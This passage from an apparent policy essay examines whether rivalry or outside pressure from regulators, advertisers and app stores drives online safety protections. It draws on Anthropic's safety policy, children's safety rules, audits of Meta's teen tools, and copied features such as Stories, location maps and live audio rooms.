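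Anthropic hoped its safety policy would lead its own staff to treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, and so finish them faster. It also hoped other companies would introduce similar policies, which might become industry standards or influence laws. When a model crossed one of the policy's thresholds, Anthropic would add the safeguards itself and use its test results to persuade other companies and governments to act. Some later safeguards would probably be too difficult for one company, but Anthropic hoped that by then the dangers would be obvious and governments would help.

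Lantern's example doesn't change Harbor's figures in the original payoff table, so Harbor would still drop its check unless the example influenced it in some other way. The example might convince doubtful managers at Harbor that the check is affordable, in which case Harbor would be copying in order to learn. It might also give customers, employees and journalists a standard to hold Harbor to. Or it might give legislators a model for a law, though a race to the top that works through legislators is hard to distinguish from outside pressure.

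Anthropic's verdict on its Responsible Scaling Policy after two and a half years is mixed. It believes the policy led it to build better safeguards and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar policies within months. It also considers the cost of the stricter safeguards it introduced in May 2025 reasonable, even though it acted alone.

The attempt to build agreement about the risks mostly failed. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either, and more powerful models come out before the longer studies are finished. Governments also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. A single company may be unable to provide the strictest safeguards, and Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that calls the highest standard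 of security against theft "currently not possible".

The 2026 policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic seems to be admitting that setting an example has limits. A company can be the first to adopt protections that put it at little disadvantage, but those are the protections that competition was least likely to remove anyway.

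### Whether users can judge, and whether they leave

Companies that compete on trust can gain users by seeming safe, whether or not they keep their promises. People on Facebook could see who was able to read their profile, but not whether a Like button was tracking which pages they visited. Srinivasan argues that Facebook made false and misleading statements about tracking for a decade, and that these may have led people to choose it over its competitors.

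One reply is that most users don't need to check a platform's protections themselves, as long as someone does and objects publicly. In early 2009, Facebook changed its terms so that it could keep using material people had removed from the site. Probably few users read the new terms, but Facebook restored the old ones after a public outcry. Public scrutiny of this kind works better for published terms than for processes carried out by staff.

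Users may also know about a problem and stay anyway. In 2018, news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used data from tens of millions of Facebook accounts without permission, and public sentiment towards the company fell more sharply than ever before. Yet when Meta, Facebook's parent company, studied the effects of such sentiment, it found no significant and consistent effect on how often people posted, commented or liked things, or on its advertising revenue. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described both findings when it rejected the Federal Trade Commission's claim that Meta was an illegal monopoly.

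The regulator argued that unhappy users stayed because they had nowhere else to go. The judge thought they had plenty of alternatives, especially TikTok and YouTube, and that the surveys mostly measured reactions to the news. The regulator's explanation is more encouraging for competition on trust, because it implies that a serious rival might have forced Meta to protect users better. If users were free to leave and didn't, then m, the business that moves when a company drops a protection, may have been close to zero.

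However, I would not read too much into the Meta study, and neither side's explanation is conclusive. General dislike of a company is different from a choice between two similar apps, one of which protects its users better, and Facebook was worried about that kind of choice in 2011. The judge also left open whether networks for friends and family had been a separate market in 2012 and 2014, when Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp. In October 2026 the regulator was still asking an appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

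### The content cartel argument

Shared databases may spread mistakes and censorship along with the protection. Douek uses the term "content cartels" for arrangements in which platforms work together to remove material or people without adequate oversight.

Suppose five apps each mislabel 10 different harmless pictures a year as terrorist material. Each app removes 10 harmless pictures if they work separately, but 50 if they share fingerprints and trust one another's labels. Sharing spreads correct labels in the same way, so the apps can't get the benefit without the risk unless someone checks the entries.

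Mistakes have happened even with child abuse images, which are comparatively easy to define. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation added an album cover by the rock band Scorpions to its database. Internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia entry, and most people in Britain could no longer edit any page on Wikipedia.

Terrorist material is much harder to judge, because journalists, academics and human rights groups have good reasons to share it. YouTube has deleted over a hundred thousand videos belonging to the Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of abuses in Syria. In April 2019 a French government unit told the Internet Archive, a digital library, to remove more than 500 web addresses as terrorist propaganda. They included a page of out-of-copyright books and a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings. Each of these mistakes affected one site, but a shared database could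 spread one to every platform that uses it.

When Douek was writing, nobody outside GIFCT could see what was in its database or who had added it, and there was no established way to challenge an entry. After the Christchurch attack, GIFCT's members announced that they had added more than 800 fingerprints. Outsiders couldn't tell whether these included legitimate news reports, or what share of the copies in circulation they covered. A secret list that many platforms follow is also an obvious target for a government that wants to silence its critics.

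Douek expects such arrangements to keep expanding. People have already proposed shared systems for foreign influence campaigns, faked videos and hate speech, usually citing the child abuse databases as the model. When a category is harder to define, each decision is more controversial, and a company gains more by acting with others to share the blame.

She proposes building independent oversight into these systems from the start rather than ending the sharing. A small site without access to good tools may remove far more than it needs to, as JustPaste.it nearly did, and an established process might help it resist quiet pressure from a government. The objection is much weaker against PhotoDNA than against GIFCT, because nearly everyone agrees about what should be in PhotoDNA's database.

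Early plans for shared systems often included outside oversight, but Douek found that it had not been put in place. Competition is unlikely to provide it. If one platform wrongly removes a video, the user can post it on another, but switching does not help if every platform uses the same faulty entry in a shared system.

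## The case that law, advertisers and app stores decide

Two companies can make the same choice without copying each other or competing for careful customers. In the original payoff table, for example, a fine of $3 million a year for dropping the check on new speakers would lead both Lantern and Harbor to keep it. A journalist who hadn't heard of the fine might think one had followed the other.

The penalty has to be large enough and likely enough to outweigh what a company gains by dropping the check. That gain is at most $2 million, so a fine above $2 million is enough if the regulator catches every offender. If it catches only one in four, the fine has to be above $8 million.

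According to the third view, most protections spread through pressure from governments, advertisers and app stores. Rival platforms look alike because they answer to the same ones, which is the coercive pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described. If this view is right, companies would add protections around legal deadlines and public scandals, and would relax them when the pressure eased, even if no rival had done so first.

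### Apple's rule for apps with user posts

Most iPhone owners get all their apps from Apple's App Store. Apple's App Review Guidelines require any app that carries users' posts to have ways to filter objectionable material, to report it and get a timely response, and to block abusive users. Apple can reject or remove an app that lacks them. A company that clones a rival's photo app will therefore include a report button even if its managers never looked at the rival's button, so the same button in two iPhone apps is very weak evidence of copying.

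The social network Parler shows how much this rule can matter. Parler moderated lightly and was popular with supporters of Donald Trump. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Apple gave it 24 hours to produce a plan for moderating posts, then removed it from the App Store. Parler returned in May with software that labelled hateful posts and hid them from iPhone users, though web users could still click through and read them.

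This is an unusually clear test because the company and its competitors were the same in both places, and the protection was stronger where Apple had power. But Parler was small and had a lot to lose. Apple would probably hesitate to remove Instagram, because its own customers would miss it. Apple's reviewers can also press a report button much more easily than they can find out what happens to the report.

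### Advertisers and the end of GARM

Advertisers can penalise a platform by taking their money elsewhere. In June 2020 American civil rights groups asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for a month because of hate speech, and more than a thousand joined the boycott. Unilever, one of the world's largest advertisers, announced that it would stop buying Facebook advertisements in the United States. The same day, Mark Zuckerberg said Facebook would label posts that broke its rules but were left up because they were newsworthy, and he banned more kinds of hateful advertisement.

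That September, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter agreed to use common definitions of harmful content. They had negotiated these with the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which the World Federation of Advertisers had set up in 2019. The rivals' definitions became more alike because the same advertisers had asked all three for the same thing.

The boycott did little financial damage. Facebook's revenue from July to September was 22% higher than a year earlier, since most of its advertisers were small businesses that kept buying ads. Embarrassment may have mattered more than lost sales, or Facebook may have feared that the boycott would grow.

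The federation shut GARM down in August 2024, within days of a lawsuit from X, formerly Twitter. The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee had accused GARM of organising illegal boycotts. The federation denied breaking the law but said it couldn't afford the fight. Individual companies could still take their advertisements elsewhere, but they had lost a way to act together.

If advertisers had been holding content rules in place, platforms should have relaxed them afterwards. Meta did relax its rules five months later, but a US election took place in between, so the timing can't show which change mattered.

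### What the Digital Services Act changed

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their design creates, including risks to children. It also bans platforms from using data about children's behaviour to choose which advertisements to show them, a practice called profiling. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

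The ban on profiling should be a good solution to the prisoner's dilemma. A platform that alone stops targeted advertising to teenagers may lose revenue to its rivals, but if all of them have to stop, none gains an advantage. Wood (2024), in *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, found that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had all stopped this kind of advertising. They introduced some restrictions in 2021 and completed the change in 2023, as the DSA began to apply.

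The DSA also requires platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use a personal profile, but they don't have to make it the default. The law led all four companies to offer one, but only as an option that users have to find and choose. This suggests that outside pressure and competition can operate together, with the law setting a minimum and competition giving companies little reason to exceed it.

### Counting the protections for children

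Children's protections are probably the best test of the third view, because several new laws arrived within a few years and the companies announced their changes. Wood studied whether regulation had changed the services children use. He did the study for the Digital Futures for Children centre, a joint project of the London School of Economics and the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation.

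Wood first wrote to 50 companies asking what they had changed since 2017 and why. Only eight replied, and they revealed little. He then searched the websites of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, as well as news reports, for changes meant to improve children's privacy or safety. If one announcement covered several changes, he recorded each separately. He classified the changes by type and noted any law the company mentioned.

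By early 2024 Wood had found 128 changes. Meta had announced 61, TikTok 31, Google 25 and Snap 11. The busiest year was 2021, with 42 changes. Companies had to start complying that year with the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually known as the Children's Code.

| Type of change | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Accounts start out private | 63 |
| Tool | Parents can set a time limit | 37 |
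| Information | A warning about a suspicious message | 21 |
| Support | A new way to report another user | 7 |

The peak alone is weak evidence for the Code's influence. TikTok had hardly begun to operate outside China in 2017, so the total would probably have grown anyway. The total also depends on what the researcher counts. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025), which covered YouTube, TikTok, Meta and Snapchat, found 352 press releases and blog posts about youth online safety features from 2019 to 2024.

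The kind of change is stronger evidence of the Code's influence. The Code requires children's settings to give high privacy by default unless the company has a compelling reason to do otherwise. From 2017 to 2020, the companies mostly introduced tools. They made only 12 of their 63 changes to defaults before 2021, then made 25 in 2021, 21 of them in the summer or early autumn. A general rise in concern about children could explain more announcements of every kind, but it explains less well why companies turned to the kind of protection the Code required.

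The companies rarely named a law in their announcements. Wood found five references in total, four to the DSA and one to an EU directive on video services, and none to the Children's Code. He thinks companies have little reason to praise a regulation when doing so might encourage more regulation. That's plausible, but without any references to the Code, his case for its influence rests mostly on dates and on the type of change.

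Wood is also not neutral about the Code. He was a deputy commissioner at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator that wrote it, and 5Rights campaigned for it. His figures are easy to check because the report lists every change, but another researcher might have put less weight on the Code and more on pressure from American politicians.

### Private accounts for teenagers in 2021

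Three of the changes in 2021 were similar enough to look like copying. Wired-Gov's *ICO’s Children’s Code will help protect children online* (2020) reports when the Code's transition period started, and the rest of the timeline comes from the companies' announcements.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2020 | The Code comes into force, and companies have a year to comply |
| 13 January 2021 | TikTok makes all accounts of users under 16 private by default |
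| July 2021 | Instagram makes new accounts of users under 16 private by default |
| 10 August 2021 | YouTube says it will make uploads by users aged 13 to 17 private by default |
| 2 September 2021 | The ICO begins monitoring compliance |

Rivalry could explain the order. TikTok moved first, and Instagram and YouTube may have followed so as not to look careless. Instagram acted six months after TikTok, which would have been long enough to copy a default setting. Both companies also set the age limit at 16, though the Code covers everyone under 18. Imitation could explain the shared limit, but so could EU data protection law, which sets 16 as the usual age at which people can consent to the use of their data. Instagram also used 18 in some countries.

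The other details fit copying less well. Fox (2021) announced in *Strengthening privacy and safety for youth on TikTok* that TikTok's change applied to existing accounts as well as new ones. Instagram left existing public accounts alone and showed their owners a notice about the benefits of going private. YouTube changed who could see each uploaded video rather than who could see an account. Each company seems to have met a general standard in the way that suited it. The BBC's *Children's internet code* reported complaints that the Code left many businesses unsure what to do, which would also lead to different solutions.

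The best evidence for the regulator's influence is what the companies told legislators. In September 2020, four months before TikTok changed its default, one of its executives told a British parliamentary committee that the Code was "already changing our business operations". A year later, Google's written evidence said it had added protections for children to comply with the Code. Snap told the US Senate that it had complied too, and was considering how to apply the Code in other countries. (Wood, who collected these statements, points out that all four companies belong to a trade body that sued to stop a similar law in California.)

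Announcing Google's changes in *Giving kids and teens a safer experience online*, Brooks (2021) wrote that some countries were introducing regulations, and that as Google complied with them it was looking for ways to give children a consistent experience worldwide. So where the law didn't require the protections, Google seems to have added them for convenience rather than because of competition.

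Beeban Kidron, who chairs 5Rights and championed the Code in Parliament, saw the timing as evidence of the Code's influence, asking Tech Monitor why else three global companies would make such similar announcements in the weeks before the deadline. The companies may have been responding to other pressure at the time. Bloomberg Government's *Social Platforms Feel Policy Pressure on Teen Privacy Controls* (2021) attributed the changes to policy pressure in general. That explanation still supports the third view, but it credits more governments with the changes.

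The deadline doesn't explain why TikTok acted almost eight months early. It may have wanted to look better than its rivals while American politicians were threatening to ban it. One of its executives later told the Senate that TikTok was trying to put teenagers' safety "ahead of other platforms". This sounds like TikTok was competing on trust, though he was speaking to people who could regulate the company. Wood adds that companies sometimes act early to show that they don't need regulation, or to influence what a regulator will later expect.

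I think the regulator explains the 2021 sequence better than rivalry does, although rivalry may have influenced who went first. The protection also required fairly little sacrifice from the platforms. Meta's *Giving Young People a Safer, More Private Experience on Instagram* (2021) reports that eight in ten young people accepted the private setting in a test. A modest penalty would have been enough to make such a default worthwhile, and the threatened one was large. 5Rights Foundation's *Raft of tech changes to protect children* (2021) gives a maximum fine of £17.5 million, and for the biggest companies the law allowed more, up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

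The regulator shares this opinion. The ICO said in *Children are better protected online in 2022 than they were in 2021* (2022) that its action had prompted private accounts, limits on messages from adults, and an end to bedtime notifications. These claims are about what companies changed and don't show how well the changes worked.

### Testing Instagram's promises

In September 2024 Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which automatically put all teenagers on Instagram into stricter settings. It did so shortly before a congressional hearing on the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill Meta had lobbied against. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) tested whether these settings and Instagram's older safety tools worked.

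The researchers started from Meta's list of 53 safety announcements. They left out four that weren't mainly about safety and two that they couldn't test properly. For each of the other 47, they wrote a realistic scenario and acted it out on iPhones with invented accounts. The accounts represented teenagers, supervising parents, and adults or teenagers trying to reach a child. The former Meta safety executive Arturo Béjar ran the first tests in March 2025. Cybersecurity for Democracy, an academic research group, repeated the tests with him that summer.

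A red rating meant that a tool no longer existed or that a user could bypass it in under three minutes. Yellow meant that it worked but had a serious limitation, such as requiring the user to find it and switch it on. Green meant that it worked as Meta described.

| Rating | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 64% |
| Yellow | 9 | 19% |
| Green | 8 | 17% |

Nine of the red tools never appeared, whatever the researchers did to trigger them. In March, an adult could message a teenager who didn't follow them, which Meta had said was impossible. Meta later fixed this but left the test accounts' conversations in place. According to Reuters reporter Horwitz, a filter for bullying messages failed even on the phrases Meta had used in a press release to promote it. A mode that silenced notifications at night worked, as did a rule requiring parents to approve changes to a child's settings.

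Meta called the findings misleading. Its spokesman said that the report misrepresented how the tools worked, and that teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. These claims don't directly contradict the tests, because a filter that misses some sensitive content can still reduce how much the average teenager sees. Fairplay also acknowledges that its method can't measure how often children come to harm. To settle the matter, Meta would have to publish the data behind its claims.

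The report has other weaknesses. Several of the groups behind it want stricter laws, and two of them were founded by bereaved parents. The scoring is strict, since a tool that reduces harm without preventing it can't be rated green. But Horwitz repeated some of the tests and got similar results. For example, Instagram blocked a teenager's search for "skinny thighs" but showed anorexia-related posts for "skinnythighs". He also saw internal documents in which Meta's safety staff warned that the company had failed to maintain its systems for detecting posts about eating disorders and self-harm. Meta said it had since fixed the search problems that the documents described.

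This is close to what Meyer and Rowan would have predicted. Meta had good reasons to show parents and legislators a long list of tools, but much less reason to keep every tool working. Anyone who judged Instagram's protections by its announcements, as Wood mostly had to, would have recorded as real many protections that existed only in name.

### The same tests on four platforms

If a protection at one company exists in name only, that company may just be unusually careless. A larger audit in June 2026, by researchers from the Cybersafety Research Center, a joint initiative of New York University and Northeastern University, tested 86 features on four platforms. The CNN reporter Clare Duffy explains in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working* that a feature passed only if it worked as described and a child could realistically find and use it, and that just 35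 passed.

| Platform | Share of tested features that failed |
|---|---|
| Snapchat | 73% |
| Instagram | 66% |
| YouTube | 55% |
| TikTok | 50% |

Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* reports that nine features never appeared, 34 were broken or trivial to get round, and eight worked but were too hard for a child to find. Every feature meant to control how users treat one another failed on all four platforms. In 2019 the head of Instagram had promised to lead the industry in fighting online bullying. If companies had then competed on trust, at least one should have had a working feature of this kind.

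Instagram's private accounts for teenagers were one of the successes. This protection is the one most closely tied to the Children's Code, and a regulator can check it by opening an account. Laura Edelson, who led the audit, concluded that making the safest setting the default works very well. Filters based on lists of banned words did much worse, because a misspelled word could get past them.

The companies disputed most of the results. Meta said that a prompt asking users to reconsider a nasty comment hadn't appeared because it isn't meant to when the two people follow each other. If so, the prompt still does less than a parent would expect from the advertisement. TikTok said an internal review had found its features working. Snap objected that many of the tests involved deliberate attempts to get round its protections, but teenagers also make such attempts.

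Edelson also oversaw a review of the 2025 tests, so the two studies are not entirely independent. The audit left out parental controls, which the companies consider an important part of their protection.

### Parental controls and the law in 2026

Those controls have since become the largest platforms' main response to regulation. Wood repeated his study for 2024 to 2026 and found 108 changes across 70 platforms, including games and AI chatbots. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) reports that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had shifted from defaults to tools that users or parents must switch on.

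A default protects children even if their parents have never heard of it, while a parental control works only if a parent finds it and sets it up. Few parents seem to do so. Snap told the US Senate in 2024 that about 400,000 of its 60 million users under 18 had parental controls, fewer than one in a hundred. YouTube says that 84% of parents who have used its supervised accounts feel more confident, but that figure does not measure how many parents use them.

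Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, thinks companies may be learning to satisfy regulators without making children safer. She criticises a provision of Britain's Online Safety Act under which a company that follows the regulator's code has met its legal duty. The code then becomes the most that a company will do. She also suggests a more innocent explanation, that the four companies had already made the obvious changes to their defaults and had fewer left to make. Smaller platforms, which started later, were still adding mostly defaults. I think the innocent explanation accounts for much of the shift, but not for why the companies then chose tools that so few parents use.

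Age checks have the same problem. Wood's second study found them on 46 of the 70 platforms, often with the Online Safety Act given as the reason. But in a 2026 survey that Posos Devrani cites, almost half of children thought the checks were easy to get round, and about a third said they had done so. Where the law is unclear, as it is for some AI chatbots, lawsuits may have done more than regulators to bring in protections for teenagers.

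Companies can respond differently to the same demand, which suggests that outside pressure doesn't decide everything. In 2026, Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, asked several platforms to do more for children. 5Rights Foundation's *Ofcom intervention pushes Snap, Meta and Roblox to commit to child safety* reports that those three companies made commitments, but TikTok and YouTube made no significant ones and said their feeds were already safe. Seven in ten children aged 11 to 17 were still seeing harmful content, the same share as before the Act's duties to children began in July 2025.

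The difference may depend on how likely each company thinks a penalty is. 5Rights Foundation's *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* blames weak enforcement for poor practice at the largest companies. 5Rights wants tougher regulation, so we would expect it to say this, but the payoff table leads to the same conclusion, because a large fine won't change a company's decision if the company doesn't expect to pay it.

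Governments have begun to threaten tougher action. In Britain, Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online* describes a new power for ministers to make certain services restrict or block children's access, and a pilot of bans and curfews in the homes of 300 teenagers. In the EU, the president of the European Commission cited action under the Digital Services Act involving TikTok, Meta and X, according to Digital Watch's *Meta gives parents deeper insight into teen algorithms*. The Commission also appointed a panel to advise on age restrictions for social media. In the United States, Meta and YouTube lost in court in 2026 over claims that they had intentionally addicted and harmed young people. All four big platforms are contesting thousands of similar lawsuits.

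These threats give companies different incentives. A ban on children under a certain age encourages companies to check ages, but gives them little reason to make the service safer for children who get in anyway. Liability for harm gives companies a reason to care whether a protection works, if victims can prove what caused the harm.

### What each view predicts

The third view is easy to defend after the fact. Large technology companies are nearly always under pressure, so almost any new protection will follow a scandal, a bill or an advertiser's complaint. A fair test requires identifying the source and date of the pressure first, then checking whether companies beyond its reach behaved differently, as Parler did on the web.

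Different views can also be true of different protections at the same company. Instagram seems to have private accounts mainly because of a regulator, while Facebook kept its untag option in 2011 because of a rival. The predictions below therefore describe what should happen most often if one view is mainly right.

| | Rivalry strips protections | Rivalry spreads protections | Outside pressure decides |
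|---|---|---|---|
| Copied products | Copies launch without the protections that slow users down, and the originator later weakens its own | Copies carry the protections that users can see, and some improve on them | Copies carry what laws and app stores require, and companies add the rest after a scandal or a new rule |
| Safety staffing | One company cuts its team, and rivals follow even if they can afford to keep theirs | Companies that keep their teams gain users, advertisers or staff from those that cut | Teams grow before new legal duties begin and shrink when governments and advertisers lose interest |
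| Content rules | Rules loosen at one company after another, especially where strict rules reduce engagement | Stricter rules spread from companies that win public credit for them | Rules change at several companies at once, and differ between countries with different laws |
| AI labs | Labs weaken their commitments when a rival moves ahead without them | Labs adopt one another's safety policies before any law requires them, and customers reward the careful ones | Policies become alike on the points that laws cover, and stay different or vague elsewhere |

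## What happened to protections in copied products

Instagram's copy of Snapchat's Stories is a convenient first test of the three views because Instagram admitted the copying and anyone could see which protection was missing. Location maps, live audio rooms, item trackers and ride-hailing apps are harder to interpret because it isn't always clear who copied whom, and with trackers the later product had the better protection.

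### Screenshot alerts

In 2013, Snapchat launched Stories, which let users post photos and short videos that disappeared after 24 hours. Viewers could still keep a picture by taking a screenshot, but Snapchat alerted the person who had posted it.

Instagram launched Stories on 2 August 2016, with the same name and 24-hour limit as Snapchat's version. Instagram's head of product, Kevin Weil, admitted copying the idea and expected many other apps to do the same, according to Ingram (2016), in *Facebook Shows Its Snapchat Envy as Instagram Launches Stories*. Its chief executive, Kevin Systrom, said of Snapchat, "They deserve all the credit", in The Christian Science Monitor's *Instagram takes a page from Snapchat with Stories launch*.

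Instagram left Snapchat's screenshot alert out of Stories. Systrom said that Stories would let people share things without worrying about likes, but this reason for the product doesn't explain why the alert was missing. Some viewers liked not having it. Gizmodo (2016) said Instagram had a "major edge" over Snapchat because nobody could see who had taken a screenshot.

In February 2018 Instagram began testing a screenshot alert for Stories with a small share of its users, who saw an icon beside the name of any viewer who had taken a screenshot. NDTV Gadgets 360 pointed out that this was weaker than Snapchat's version, which sent a notification. The alert was also easy to avoid. The Next Web's *Instagram alerts people when you screenshot their Stories* (2018) explained that a viewer could put the phone in flight mode before taking the screenshot, or download the story from Instagram's website.

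Instagram ended the test in June 2018. It told Elite Daily that it was still trying to understand "what will provide the best Instagram experience for our community", which is too vague to explain the decision. While the test was running, TechCrunch guessed that Instagram wanted to see whether the alert affected engagement, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Now Alerting Users When People Screenshot Stories*. Instagram never published the results, but if people watched fewer stories once others could see that they had taken screenshots, the case would fit the view that competition leads platforms to drop protections.

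Instagram may also have decided that the screenshot alert didn't work well enough. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission accused Snapchat of deceiving users about its alert, because people with older iPhone software could easily take a screenshot without setting it off. Millions of people had also downloaded other apps that could save Snapchat pictures indefinitely. An alert that often fails could be worse than none if users trust it and post things they would otherwise keep to themselves.

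Neither explanation is complete, because Instagram used screenshot alerts elsewhere. It included one when it added disappearing photos to private messages in November 2016, and kept it after the Stories test ended, according to Duino's *Instagram will no longer notify users if someone screenshots their Story*. A photo sent to one friend is more likely to be intimate than a story shared with hundreds of followers, so the alert does more good in private messages. It also deters less viewing there, since people rarely browse private messages to pass the time.

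### What Spiegel wished Facebook would copy

Two weeks before the test ended, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, joked about Facebook, which owned Instagram. At the Code Conference in California on 29 May 2018, the journalist Kara Swisher asked him about rivals copying Snapchat's best features. TheWrap's *Snap CEO Roasts Facebook* quotes him as saying, "We'd appreciate it if they copied our data protection practices also." Engadget's *Snapchat CEO throws shade at Facebook's poor data practices* (2018) gives the same quote, except that it begins "We would really appreciate it".

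The remark is genuine, but it came when the audience was thinking of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and it wasn't about screenshots. Snap's own record was also flawed. Facebook's security chief, Alex Stamos, replied on Twitter that Snapchat's poor security had led to "mass leaks of revenge porn", as Firstpost reported. The 2014 case against Snapchat also covered a breach in which attackers collected 4.6 million usernames and phone numbers. So even if Facebook had copied Snap's practices faithfully, its users might not have been much safer.

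### Instagram's later copies of disappearing photos

Meta addressed screenshots again in October 2024, when it stopped people from capturing photos and videos set to disappear from private messages. The change was part of a campaign against sextortion, in which criminals obtain an intimate picture and threaten to publish it. Meta's *Our New Education Campaign to Help Protect Teens From Sextortion Scams* (2024) explains that the company also stopped people from opening disappearing pictures on Instagram's website, where they could have avoided the block.

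In 2026 Instagram launched Instants, a feature and separate app for sending disappearing photos to friends. Android Authority's *Social media giant spins off new app for disappearing photos* (2026) called it Instagram's answer to Snapchat. According to Meta (2026), Instants prevents recipients from taking screenshots, which is a stronger protection than Snapchat's screenshot alert. Instants also applied the existing restrictions on teenagers' accounts from the start.

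Instants sent a photo to a user's whole friends list at the tap of the shutter, with no preview or confirmation, according to Open Magazine's *Instagram's Instants Is Sending Your Photos to Everyone Without Warning*. An undo button let people take a photo back before friends saw it, but only if they realised they had sent it. Meta seems to have removed steps that would have slowed people down before sending a photo, while making photos harder to save.

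Meta also planned to remove end-to-end encryption from Instagram messages on 8 May 2026, the same month Instants became available worldwide. Gioino (2026) explains in *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* that this would let Instagram read the messages again. Users notice a blocked screenshot immediately, but an unencrypted message looks the same as an encrypted one. This is consistent with companies preferring visible protections, though one coincidence of dates is weak evidence.

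### Location maps

Snapchat launched Snap Map on 21 June 2017. It showed users' cartoon avatars on a map where they had last opened the app. Snapchat was partly following others, since Facebook's Messenger had introduced hour-long live location sharing that March. Huddleston (2017), in *In a Twist, Snapchat Rolls Out a New Feature Similar to One*, reports that Snap Map's location sharing was off by default and that a setting called Ghost Mode let users disappear from the map at any time.

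Many people thought Snapchat's map shared their location by default. Sophos quoted a British police force warning that the map showed users' positions automatically unless they chose Ghost Mode. Snopes (2017) corrected similar warnings, citing Snapchat's statement that nobody appeared on the map before choosing an audience. The concern about children was valid, because users under 18 could also choose to share their location.

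Instagram introduced a nearly identical map in August 2025 and kept the protection. Location sharing was set to "no one" by default, and users who wanted to share had to confirm the choice. Users were still alarmed, and Threads, Meta's text-based social network, soon had more than 850,000 posts on the subject. Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says 'people are confused' about how the Instagram map works* explained that users were alarmed because the map also displayed recent posts tagged with a place, so the reporter appeared at San Francisco's botanical gardens even with sharing turned off. The default protected live locations, but the map still made it much easier to see where someone had been.

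This mattered most to people hiding from someone. NNEDV's *Safety, Privacy, and Instagram’s Location Sharing Features* (2025), written for people who help survivors of domestic violence, warned that tagged posts could reveal where a survivor had recently been, and that an abuser with mutual followers or access to the survivor's account could use the map to track the survivor's movements. NNEDV's earlier *What’s the Deal with Snap Map?* had also raised the danger of account access, while praising Snapchat for making the feature opt-in.

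On 13 August the Attorneys General of 37 states (2025) asked Instagram to stop minors from sharing their location, to explain the risks to adults, and to let people turn sharing off easily. Instagram had made several changes by October, when the map reached India. Meta's *Now In India, Instagram rolls out Map feature to help people connect* (2025) lists a permanent sign showing whether sharing is on, a preview of how a tagged post will look on the map, and the removal of profile photos from those posts, but no ban on location sharing by minors.

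Meta said it made the changes because people were confused. The letter probably added some pressure, but the changes fit the users' complaints better than the first demand from the attorneys general. Instagram may have copied Snapchat in leaving location sharing off by default, or it may have had little choice. Apple's and Google's phone software already requires apps to ask before using someone's location. After the alarm over Snap Map in 2017, a map that shared locations by default would also have been very hard to defend.

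### Live audio rooms

Clubhouse, an app for live conversations in virtual rooms, launched in March 2020 and had 10 million weekly users within a year. Other companies hurried to copy it, and by the spring of 2021 ADL had listed projects at Telegram, Twitter, Spotify, Slack and Facebook.

Clubhouse itself added some basic protections late. In a blog post after a week of serious abuse reports, it wrote that it had introduced blocking, muting, in-room reporting and a button for ending a room "over the past couple months". It also had a badge that warned users about accounts blocked by several people they followed. Platformer's *In defense of blocking on Clubhouse* reported that groups could abuse the badge by blocking someone together to shut them out of popular conversations, so a competitor copying Clubhouse might have had a good reason to leave it out.

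Twitter seemed careful at first when it copied Clubhouse. Its version, Spaces, had reporting and blocking tools from its first test in December 2020, according to *Twitter’s Audio Spaces test includes transcriptions, speaker controls and reporting features* (2020). The test began with women and people from marginalised groups, and Twitter kept out anyone who had recently broken its rules. Culliford (2021), in *From Clubhouse to Twitter Spaces, social media grapples with live audio moderation*, found that Twitter also kept recordings for at least 30 days. Clubhouse deleted its recording when a room closed, unless someone had reported a problem while the room was open.

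Twitter's staff moderation of Spaces was much weaker. Dwoskin, Oremus and colleagues (2021) reported in *Twitter Spaces is being used by the Taliban and white nationalists* that Twitter had no plan for preventing abuse when it opened Spaces to a wider public in May 2021. When employees asked how the company would find rule-breaking in live speech, managers told them that the technology didn't exist and that moderators couldn't listen to tens of thousands of conversations in many languages. Staff who suggested slowing down had their concerns dismissed or were left out of meetings, according to three of them.

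By the autumn, Taliban supporters and white nationalists were hosting audio rooms on Twitter. The company scanned room titles for slurs, but a misspelled slur probably got past the filter. Twitter's software also recommended some of the abusive rooms because they were popular. Users complained that the company reacted too slowly to their reports. Twitter told The Washington Post that it prioritised such reports and had created a separate team to moderate audio.

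The Washington Post described Twitter's development of Spaces as a race against Clubhouse. The company had about a dozen people working on Spaces in 2020 and more than 100 by early 2021. But the employees the Post interviewed blamed investor pressure for Twitter's habit of releasing products before testing them for safety. The investment firm Elliott Management had taken a large stake in Twitter and was demanding faster product development, so the company might have rushed even without Clubhouse.

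Clubhouse had similar problems with live monitoring of speech and wouldn't say how it detected abuse, so it is unclear whether Twitter dropped a protection there. It is fairer to compare the teams that answered reports. Clubhouse claimed to investigate every report immediately, though outsiders couldn't check this. Twitter had the report button, but if its users' accounts are typical, the company did too little when people used it. The button is weak evidence of copying, since Apple's App Store rules require one.

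### Item trackers

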